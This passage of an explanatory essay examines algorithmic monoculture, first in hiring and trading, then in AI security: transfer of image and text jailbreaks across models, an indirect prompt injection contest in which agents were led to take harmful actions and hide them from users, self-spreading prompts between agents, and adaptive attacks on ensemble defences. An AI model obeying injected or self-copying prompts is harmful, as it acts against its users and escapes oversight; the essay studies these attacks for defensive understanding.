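Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that employers can also lose when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own recruiters. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or the algorithm. The two firms' recruiters make independent errors, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

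In a small example that follows these rules, two of three candidates are equally good and one is poor. A firm's own ranking puts the poor candidate first 10% of the time, second 40% and last 50%. The algorithm never puts the poor candidate first, puts them second 38% of the time and last 62%.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires first gets a good candidate. The other gets the runner-up on the same list, who is the poor candidate 38% of the time.

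If both firms use their own rankings, the firm that hires first takes the poor candidate 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the second firm chooses between the poor candidate and one good candidate, and it picks the poor one 30% of the time. The poor candidate therefore gets a job 37% of the time (10% + 90% × 30%).

The table shows one firm's risk of hiring the poor candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

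| | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 18.5% | 20% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 8.6% | 19% |

Using the algorithm lowers a firm's risk whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each faces a risk of 19%, compared with 18.5% if neither had. When one firm already uses the algorithm, the other lowers its own risk by one percentage point by adopting it but raises the early adopter's risk by more than ten, because both now work down the same list. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

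The loss in the example is small, as it is in most of their examples. In one case with three candidates and bell-curve errors, sharing an algorithm cut the total value of the hires by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, it lowered the average value of a hire from 0.552 to 0.551. They could also construct cases where the total fell from positive to negative, which can happen if a bad hire costs a firm more than the hire produces.

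### When the loss disappears

The paradox occurs only if the algorithm is slightly better than the recruiters. In the example, this means it puts the poor candidate second between 37% and 40% of the time. Below 37%, sharing the algorithm improves the hires overall, and above 40%, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a range exists whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on each list must be better on average than the runner-up, which makes an independent ranking valuable to the firm that hires second. Second, that firm must do better on average when its rival's ranking is less accurate, since the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

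Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates when the errors in their scores follow a normal (bell-curve) or Laplace distribution, but with Laplace errors they can fail for 15 candidates.

The effect vanishes in the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing one candidate at a time, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. It picks the runner-up on the shared list from the remaining candidates with the same probabilities it would use to pick the top name on a fresh list, so a second opinion adds nothing. These models all rely on assumptions about recruiters' mistakes rather than measurements of them.

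The frequency of very large errors matters even more in a market with many firms. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which each firm scores candidates independently, and a candidate finds work if their highest score clears a common bar. If very large errors are rare, adding firms makes it more likely that only the best candidates are hired. If they are common, a candidate's highest score mostly reflects one firm's large overestimate, and hiring gets closer to random as firms are added.

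Later work puts limits on the employers' loss. Hedden and Raghavan report that firms choosing freely between shared and independent rankings achieve at least half the best possible total value, and that the gap can be much smaller outside unusual cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit for a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Neither result limits the harm to an applicant whom every firm rejects.

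### Shared training data and shared models

Firms rarely use exactly the same algorithm, but their algorithms may share parts. *Picking on the Same Person* tested whether this is enough to make the same people fail everywhere, an effect called outcome homogenization. On three fairness datasets, training the models on the same data reliably increased the effect. The increase was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that compares only groups could miss much of it.

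Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. They adapted one image model and one text model to several tasks, using two methods. Linear probing trains a simple classifier on top of the unchanged foundation model, while fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights. Linear probing consistently produced more homogeneous outcomes. Two products built on the same model may therefore fail different people if their developers have changed it enough.

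Those were laboratory tests, but Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in several settings when they studied systems already on the market in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Improvements to the systems mostly did not reduce it. In skin diagnosis, dermatologists' errors partly predicted the systems' failures, so hard cases probably explain part of the overlap. The researchers could not determine how much came from shared data and methods.

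### Four million job applications

The largest study of real decisions is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Its data come from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. They cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. The researchers count these applicants as rejected because employers who receive thousands of applications are unlikely to look beyond the recommended applicants.

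This was mostly a partial monoculture. Only 42 models served more than one employer, and few people applied to two employers that shared a model. But the models came from the same vendor, pymetrics, which reused a person's results for 330 days, and they mostly used the same games.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or only about 21 people, were rejected every time. Independent decisions would have shut out only 0.6%, even if every position had rejected 60% of applicants. The researchers' own baseline used each position's actual rejection rate, and the share of people rejected everywhere exceeded that baseline at every number of applications.

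They compared this with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be a feature of screening by a single vendor.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Suppose each employer rejects 20% of strong applicants and 60% of weak ones, and half of all applicants are strong. The average rejection rate is 40%. Four employers judging independently would still all reject 6.6% of applicants, compared with 2.6% if every applicant had the same 40% risk. Weak applicants create the same problem here as difficult questions did earlier. Bommasani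 and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. Their data firmly establish that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but not how much of this the shared vendor caused.

Because the models were still available, the team could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. Since people don't apply for 495 jobs, the team also limited each person to models connected to those they had actually faced. People then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

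The study also found that combining results across employers can hide racial disparities. American regulators generally become concerned when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the selection rate for Black applicants fell below the four-fifths threshold by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. These results are a reason to audit each position separately, but they are not evidence that monoculture caused the disparity, because the study could not show what would have happened with several vendors.

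### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan, writing in *Philosophical Perspectives*, reject the claim that a shared algorithm shuts out more people. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs. If every job is filled, ten people will be left without work whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. The figures of 4% and 20% at the start of this section correspond to different numbers of people accepted by at least one employer, 96 with independent judgement and 80 with a shared algorithm. If each of those people got a job, independent judgement would put 16 more people in work, but there is no obvious reason why it should create jobs.

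When firms share an algorithm, a person rejected by one firm can still be hired by the next once the people ranked above them have taken other jobs. With separate algorithms, a candidate can still be rejected by every firm. This happens to someone whom every firm ranks second if each firm has a different favourite and hires only one person.

The argument corrects a common mistake and is sound for a market in which vacancies get filled, but identical rankings may themselves leave vacancies open for a while. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that firms that simply pursue the highest scores all target the same applicants, which causes congestion. Hedden and Raghavan mention such congestion as a small exception. Its size depends on how quickly firms move down their lists.

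Another objection is that a shared algorithm might leave out the same people every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings will change. They add that separate algorithms can also repeatedly leave the same person jobless. Real products don't always respond to such changes, as the pymetrics records show. An applicant could not improve their pymetrics results for almost a year, and every new model judged them on those results.

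### What the simulations found

*The effects of an “algorithmic monoculture” depend on the details* (Zewe, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, presented the study as showing that a single hiring algorithm is less of a problem for job seekers than earlier research suggested. In the study's simulations, an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than the article implies.

Each run had 1,000 candidates. With an ordinary shared algorithm, every firm saw the same imperfect estimate of each candidate's value. With separate algorithms, each firm had its own estimate, with independent errors of the same typical size. In a third arrangement, which Hedden and Raghavan call an ensemble, all firms used the average of those separate estimates. The ensemble was best at selecting candidates, separate algorithms were slightly worse, and the ordinary shared algorithm was worst, whatever the number of firms.

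Averaging explains the ranking. The typical error in one estimate was half the typical difference between candidates, and averaging ten independent estimates cuts that error to about a third. Separate algorithms together contain the same information, but each hiring decision uses only part of it.

Another simulation tracked how well firms learned from experience over 200 rounds of hiring. If a good candidate does badly at first through bad luck, firms that share one record may all stop hiring them, while firms with different information may give them another chance. Firms that started with separate information did better than firms that shared one set, even though competition forced all of them to try some lower-ranked candidates. As before, pooling the separate information gave the best hires overall.

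So the simulations support pooling many independent judgements, not having every firm buy the same product. Hedden and Raghavan concede that pooling may be impractical, since someone would have to collect the separate judgements. They also point out that the simulations overstate how well separate algorithms perform, because real ones make correlated errors, as language models from different companies do.

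### Applicants who gain

A shared ranking can benefit the people near the top of it. In Peng and Garg's model, an applicant who qualifies for an offer from one firm qualifies at all of them and can choose the job they like best. With separate algorithms, they might get an offer only from their fifth choice. Similarly, when schools break ties between pupils by lottery, using one lottery for all schools gives more pupils one of their top choices than holding a separate lottery at each school.

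Several offers may also help an applicant negotiate higher pay, although Hedden and Raghavan note that the research mostly concerns people who already have jobs. When employers use separate algorithms, applicants with the time and money to send out many applications have an advantage, because each application is another chance to get a high score. Extra applications achieve little when employers share one score.

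These gains go to people who would probably have found some job anyway. When firms share a ranking, an applicant just below the cutoff loses the chance that one firm will see something the others missed. Whether that tradeoff is fair depends partly on how accurate the ranking is. Bommasani and colleagues could not test how well the pymetrics models predicted job performance.

### Models that trade alike

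Two firms with identical rankings of job applicants still hire different people, because once one firm hires an applicant, the other has to choose someone else. Financial markets lack this safeguard. Two investment funds can sell the same stock at the same moment, and each sale lowers the price for the other.

Suppose ten funds own the same stock, and each fund's sale would lower its price by one percentage point. If all ten use a model that sells after a 5% fall, a 5% fall becomes a 15% fall. If they instead sell at different thresholds, such as 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, only the first fund sells and the fall stops at 6%. When the funds share a model, failure can spread between them as a worm spreads between machines, even without an attack.

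Something similar has happened in financial markets without modern AI. In August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within a few days. Most likely, at least one large fund sold in a hurry and pushed down the prices of shares that the others also held. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, argued that lenders' converging methods of judging credit also failed together when economic conditions changed.

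Gary Gensler, while chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, raised the worry that foundation models could have a similar effect, as *Picking on the Same Person* noted in 2022. This remains a conjecture. Models that give the same wrong answers in exams will not necessarily make the same trades, because funds give them different data, instructions and limits on risk. Funds also have a reason to differ, because there is little profit in buying a share after everyone else has bought it. But that incentive is weakest in a panic, when a fund that waits for others to sell gets a lower price. Regulators could test the conjecture by checking whether funds' trades become more alike after they adopt the same model, especially on days when prices fall sharply.

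## How one attack works on many models

Researchers say an attack transfers if it was made against one AI model and also works on another. Attackers gain a great deal from this. The more readily attacks transfer, the less security a buyer gets from using models from several companies.

### Altered images that fool several networks

Researchers first observed transfer in programs that recognize images. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. The same altered picture often fooled a separately trained network too. An attacker could therefore develop altered pictures on their own network and use them against one whose weights they had never seen.

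One common explanation is that networks trained on similar pictures, with the same goal, learn similar rules for labeling them. A second, overlapping explanation is that the networks may rely on the same faint patterns, such as textures that happen to go with a label in the training data. An attacker who alters such a pattern fools every network that depends on it.

A third explanation is that different networks have gradients that point in similar directions. A network's gradient describes how much its error would grow if each number in the picture changed slightly, and many attacks change the picture in the direction that raises the error fastest. If two networks have equally large gradients, a small change along the first network's gradient raises the second's error by cos θ times as much as the first's, where θ is the angle between the gradients. At 60 degrees, the second network's error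 rises half as much. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and two random directions among so many are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.014. Strong transfer therefore suggests that the networks have learned something in common.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tested when an attack on some models also works on others. They trained ten networks of the same design on the same pictures from different random starts, then looked for a single alteration to make 20 pictures of one class pass for another. Alterations to the pictures worked about as well on new networks as on the ones attacked, or slightly less well, but alterations to the numbers inside a network rarely worked on networks other than the ones attacked.

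Two imaginary networks show how an altered input can work on both models when a change to their internal numbers works on only one. Both networks calculate the same two numbers from a picture, *a* and *b*, and output *a*. The first network stores *a* in slot 1 and *b* in slot 2, and the second does the reverse. They give the same output for every picture, so an altered picture that fools one also fools the other. But adding 5 to slot 1 changes only the first network's output, because the second network stores *b* there.

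Attacks transferred far more often in Gupta and colleagues' test than between the separately trained copies in Zhang and colleagues' test with traffic signs. One likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues looked for a single alteration that worked on 20 pictures at once, which favours weaknesses that networks share over the quirks of one network.

### Text jailbreaks and image jailbreaks

In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that some text jailbreaks also transfer between models. They used a computer search to find strings of text that made two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, answer harmful requests. The same strings worked more than 85% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026). Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users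 had shared, which may be why GPT-3.5 was the easiest of the three to jailbreak.

All these models are long out of date, and later attempts to transfer text jailbreaks gave mixed results. Image jailbreaks transferred much less well. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested them on more than 40 open-weight models that accept both pictures and text. The researchers could always find an image that jailbroke the model they attacked, but it had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same language model inside. An image that jailbroke eight models at once still failed on a ninth.

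They then tried pairs of nearly identical models, which had the same starting weights but differed in that one had seen some extra training data. An image made for one model partly worked on the other. It raised a score for harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model attacked. Further training of a single model also weakened the effect. An image made after the first of three passes through the training data raised the score only from about 30% to 40% by the end of the third. Strong transfer required attacking eight models closely related to the target together.

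Many of these models consist of a language model and a separate image reader, joined by an adapter that turns a picture into internal numbers for the language model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks transfer poorly because an altered picture acts much like a change inside the network, and each model arranges its internal numbers differently. Text reaches all the models in the same form. When the team searched for text jailbreaks against pairs of such models, a jailbreak's success rate on the other models ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher on those with the same language model. Image jailbreaks transferred only between models with closely matching internal numbers.

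This account fits the evidence well for models built with adapters, but it gives less reason to expect the same protection in a model trained on images and text together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues also stress that their failure to find transferable images does not prove that none exist.

### What predicts transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict which text jailbreaks would transfer between models. They applied 33 known kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models, and collected ten answers to each. They counted a jailbreak as strong on a model if the model's answers were, on average, both harmful and useful to the person asking.

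The team used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how alike two models are. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represents most similarly, then compared the two lists. The score is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 60 prompts, the score is 60/140, or 0.43.

Strong jailbreaks were more likely to transfer between models. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented prompts similarly. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so choosing models that represent prompts differently does not guarantee protection.

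The team then made models more alike through distillation, training three student models only on answers that teachers from other model families gave to harmless requests. In one pair the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 matching prompts in 100 to 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, whether they were old or newly made against the student.

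This matters for monoculture because companies often train models on a rival's outputs. The effect crossed model families, whereas subliminal learning appeared only between models with the same base. The teacher's answers contained no harmful material, so filtering for it would not have prevented the effect. The experiment did not test whether two students of one teacher become vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

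### Attacks that beat the strongest model

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent models and reports the results of a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid this from its user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

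The organizers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks supports this, since it worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But attacks that beat resistant models can work more widely than other attacks even if the models share no particular flaw. Suppose that each attack has a strength, each model has a level of resistance, and an attack succeeds when its strength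 exceeds the model's resistance. Any attack that works on the most resistant model will then work on all the others.

In biologists' terms, such attacks would have no specificity. The contest's attacks had some specificity, because those that beat Opus 4.5 failed on other models 19% to 56% of the time. Some of those failures were due to chance, as many attacks also failed when the organizers repeated them on the same model. But the figures may overstate how well attacks transfer, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

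Either explanation suggests that adding a weaker model from another company is a poor way for a buyer to gain security. Text that beats the strongest model will often beat the weaker one too, and the weaker one may also let in attackers who can't beat the strongest.

### Counting the attacks needed for a whole group

Transfer rates describe one attack at a time. An attacker who wants to break a whole group of models may use several, so the cost depends on how many different attacks the group requires. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure of this in October 2026. For a given harmful request and a group of *M* models, systemic adversarial robustness is

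SAR = *k* / *M*

where *k* is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the models.

Suppose one attack breaks three models in a group of six, a second breaks two more, and a third breaks the last. If no smaller set of attacks can break all six, the SAR for breaking the whole group is 3/6. If the first attack instead breaks five models, one more attack is enough to break the sixth, and the SAR falls to 2/6. Breaking half the group takes one attack in either case, so the SAR for half is 1/6.

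A low SAR means that a few attacks can break many models. If each attack costs $20,000 to develop, breaking all six models costs $60,000 in the first case and $40,000 in the second. Each model may be just as easy to break on its own in the second case as in the first, so tests of single models could miss the difference.

The measure gives every model equal weight, although one may have a thousand times as many users as another. A group can therefore have a high SAR even when a single attack reaches nearly all users.

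Nobody can try every possible text, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate SAR with a greedy search. They look for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set the broken models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until they have broken the chosen share of models. If no joint attack works, they attack a single model.

The greedy search can overestimate *k* in two ways. The first is that picking the attack with the biggest gain at each step may not lead to the smallest set. Suppose one attack breaks models 1, 2 and 3, another breaks 4, 5 and 6, and a third breaks 1, 2, 4 and 5. The search starts with the third attack because it breaks four models, and then needs both of the others to reach models 3 and 6. It therefore counts three attacks, although the other two would have been enough on their own.

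The search may also miss attacks. If it misses a single text that could break all six models, the estimate will be too high. The team proved a limit on the first kind of error. If each step breaks at least a fraction *α* of the models that the best possible attack would break, the greedy count is at most 1 + (ln *τ*)/*α* times the true count, where *τ* is the number of models to break. For six models and a perfect search (*α* = 1), that is about 2.8 times. But *α* is unknown in practice, and no efficient method can guarantee a value for it. A high SAR therefore shows only that this search used many attacks, and a better search might use fewer.

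### What distillation did to SAR

The team began with small programs that recognize handwritten digits. A group of 20 programs with different designs and training had a higher SAR than a group whose programs differed only in their random starting weights. The team then trained 20 varied programs on images labelled by a single teacher. The SAR fell substantially, although each program was about as easy to break as before.

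Two groups of language models, one of six and one of eight, were fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and then on that of Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the mean number of attacks needed per harmful request.

| Group and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, break all | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
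| Eight models, break all | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

Every step lowered the number, but by uneven amounts. For breaking all the models, training on DeepSeek-R1 lowered it by 6% in the group of six and 25% in the group of eight, and later training on Opus 4.6 lowered it by a further 44% and 6%, respectively. Each group was trained on the two teachers in the same order, so the figures can't separate the effect of Opus from the effect of more fine-tuning.

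In a third group, made up of ten small models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared SAR with individual robustness, the share of attacks on single models that fail. After distillation from DeepSeek-R1, the SAR for breaking 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. They take the larger drop in SAR as a sign that it detects a danger that tests of individual models understate.

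However, a larger percentage fall in SAR does not prove that the models share more weaknesses. Suppose each attack has an independent 25% chance of breaking each model. After *n* attacks, 0.75^*n* of the models are still unbroken, so it takes about 8.0 attacks to leave only 10% unbroken. If each model's chance of resisting an attack falls by 5.3%, from 75% to 71%, it takes about 6.7 attacks, or 16% fewer, even though the models' weaknesses are still independent. The digit experiment is better evidence of shared weaknesses because individual robustness hardly changed in it.

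Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. The method counts a model as already broken if it answers a plain harmful request, so breaking a group would take fewer attacks if its models had become less likely to refuse. The group of six had not been through safety training, according to the paper's appendix. Distillation may have made those models better at following instructions in general, including harmful ones. To isolate the effect of a common teacher, researchers would need to compare these groups with groups whose members each learned from a different teacher.

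The groups were also small, and the attacks had full access to every model's weights, which outsiders don't have for hosted models. The main results come from one family of attacks, which adds strings of text to a request. The appendix reports the same trend for other types, including complete rewordings, but those tests used at most 25 requests. The study makes it plausible that a popular teacher model leaves its students with shared weaknesses, but it does not establish how large the effect is among leading commercial models.

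### Prompts that spread between agents

So far an attacker has had to send the attack to each model. AI agents that read each other's messages and files can also pass a malicious prompt to one another, so it spreads like a computer worm.

Researchers showed in 2024 that attacks can spread between AI agents and applications. In Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, an agent copied a malicious prompt and passed it to connected agents. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how Gu and colleagues, in *Agent Smith*, spread a jailbreak through altered images that agents kept in memory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes Morris II, which was named after the 1988 worm and spread a self-copying prompt between AI applications.

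*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) tested whether a prompt could spread between personal assistants that have no direct contact. In its simulations, people asked their assistants to read and write ordinary documents, which they then shared with colleagues or friends. A prompt hidden in one document could enter an assistant's memory and then the next document it wrote. The main version of the attack also relied on an outside server run by the attacker, which restored the prompt to its full form each time.

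Every simulation used copies of a single model. Most had 3 to 12 assistants and started with one infected document, while the larger ones had 30 assistants and started with three.

| Model | Assistants reached in small groups | Assistants reached in groups of 30 | Chance of infection from reading an infected document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% | 76% |
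| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% | 100% |

In the groups of 30, each assistant infected early on passed the infection to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, so the outbreaks grew. More than half of the infected assistants did not infect any others, while the busiest fifth caused 69% of the infections. In one simulation, a widely read document stayed in circulation most of the time and led to 22 of the 30 infections.

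In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found more limited spread when agents had to persuade each other through conversation. They bred prompts by repeatedly keeping and altering the ones that spread best. The most successful prompts kept spreading through chains of agents that talked in pairs and afterwards remembered only what they had written in files. Agents reworded other prompts until little of the original message remained. Prompts with harmful aims generally spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with work to do were harder to infect than idle ones. A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped almost all infection, even when the researchers bred new prompts to overcome it.

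Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the attacker's server, which kept the prompt from degrading, and from the lack of any such warning. Agents also trusted messages less when they believed the messages came from a social network. This may help explain why Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread prompts on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but none that spread very successfully. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts within 72 hours that contained instructions aimed at AI readers. It also cites an OpenAI report that self-copying prompts emerged while the company trained its models against attacks, with no effects outside the simulated tools.

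### Would a mixture of models slow the spread?

None of these studies compared how one prompt spreads through a mixed group and a uniform group under the same conditions. Papadopoulos and colleagues predict that a prompt's message is less likely to stay intact in a mixed group.

Lively's formula for mixed hosts suggests that the benefit could be large if the prompts are specific to one model. Suppose a group is split evenly between two models, and a prompt that works on one fails completely on the other. Each infected assistant would then infect half as many others on average, 0.65–1.05 instead of 1.3–2.1, and most outbreaks would die out.

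There is some evidence that attack prompts are specific to one model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that the prompt had to be prepared separately for each model, which took 4,002 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The attempt on Grok 4.6 was abandoned after 571 runs because of the cost, and the paper warns that this does not show the model to be immune. But separate preparation shows only that each model had its own best prompt. The paper does not report whether a prompt made for one model could also infect another.

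Results from *Mind Viruses* suggest that attacks are only partly specific to the model they were developed on. Prompts evolved on Claude Haiku 4.5 to make agents take some action usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, and GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of them and often recognized the prompt as a worm. Mixing Haiku with Gemini would therefore have done little to slow the spread. Mixing it with Sonnet would have slowed the spread considerably, and using only Sonnet would have stopped it.

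Image attacks may be more specific to one model than text attacks are. Based on Schaeffer and colleagues' results, an altered image like those in *Agent Smith* would probably fail on agents that run a different model, unless the attacker designed it to work on both models.

Variety in the surrounding software seems to offer less protection. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a worm that spread without human action between different agent frameworks, the programs that give a model its memory and tools. It travelled in files that the agents would later reread. Frameworks that share little code can still pass the same text to a model.

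Mixing models can also expose a group to harmful influence. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studied debates among different models in which one was malicious. Its findings do not support a general claim that mixed groups are safe or unsafe.

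## Whether diversity slows attackers of AI systems

A mixture of models can stop a prompt that works on only one of them, but the attacker can then write a second prompt. Whether they do depends on how much effort it would take and how much they would gain from it.

### What an attack has to earn

A simple model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose all the targets together are worth *V* to an attacker. Diversity divides them into *k* equally valuable groups, and each group needs its own attack, which costs *c* to develop. Attacking a group pays only if

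*V* / *k* > *c*

If *V* is 100 and *c* is 5, the attacker breaks even with 20 groups, and attacks become unprofitable with more than 20. If AI cuts *c* to 0.5, attacks become unprofitable only with more than 200 groups.

Below that threshold, diversity may only reduce the attacker's profit. With ten groups and a *c* of 5, the attacker spends 50 to collect 100, and the victims lose as much as if they were all alike. Diversity protects them better if the attacker's budget is small. An attacker with 10 to spend can break only two of the ten groups when *c* is 5, but all ten when *c* is 0.5.

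If one attack works on several products, *k* has to count the distinct attacks needed, as systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) does, not the brands. With 40 equally valuable brands and attacks that each work on four of them, the attacker needs only ten attacks and gains a tenth of the total value from each.

Even that count can mislead when some attacks work on more brands than others. Suppose one attack works on 30 of the 40 brands, and each of the other ten needs its own. The attacker then needs 11 attacks to break every brand. They bring in about 9 each on average, but the first brings in 75 and the others only 2.5 each. If *c* is 5, a sensible attacker develops just the first attack, and only the ten unusual brands are safe.

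The model also assumes that the attacker wants to reach many targets. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one AI model to answer. More variety gives that person more AI models to try, and they only have to break the weakest one.

### Combined models and attackers who know about them

Some defences run several models on the same input and take a vote, or raise an alarm when the models disagree. Researchers first tried this with programs that recognize images, hoping an altered image that fooled one program would not fool the others.

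In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations against attackers who knew how they worked. One joined three detectors of altered images, designed by separate teams. Attackers needed an average distortion of 0.11, measured as the total change to the image, to fool the unprotected network, and 0.18 to fool the network and all three detectors. The larger distortion was still too small for people to notice.

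Images made to beat either of two detectors also beat the third more than 90% of the time, but images made to beat the third beat the others only about 20% of the time. The third detector was therefore weaker and added little to the other two. Similarly, a weaker AI model adds little protection against text that already beats the strongest one.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences, three of which combined several networks. One of the three trained its networks to rank the wrong answers differently from one another. Its designers had reported 48% accuracy under attack, and a tailored attack cut this to 0%. Another gave each network a different part of the task to learn, and its accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%. The third used networks that stored numbers at different levels of precision, and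 its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

These attackers could see inside every network, which outsiders often can't. But *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested the first of the three combinations against attackers without that access and found no significant gain. On one of two sets of images, the combination did slightly worse than an ordinary network. *CARE* (2024) reports similarly disappointing results on computer security data. One attack that always beat a single decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, beat a combination of trees only about half the time, but two other attacks beat nearly every combination at least 96% of the time.

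The models in these combinations had mostly learned the same task from the same data, so they may have been close to a monoculture despite their designers' efforts. The results are weaker evidence about models that differ more deeply.

The findings of Tramèr and colleagues also give some support for diversity, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences and each attack needed careful tuning by hand. In the model's terms, *c* was low enough that it did not stop a research team, but the team incurred it again for each new kind of defence. The paper gives no estimate of *c* because it measured how far accuracy fell, not how much expert time each attack took.

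### Safeguards around language models

Defences for language models have had similar results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers introducing the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

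That evaluation tested each defence alone, so it does not show how a stack of them would perform. It also gave the attackers a lot of computing power, because the aim was to learn whether a defence could be beaten at all. A well-funded laboratory can evidently pay *c*, but a criminal with a small budget might not be able to.

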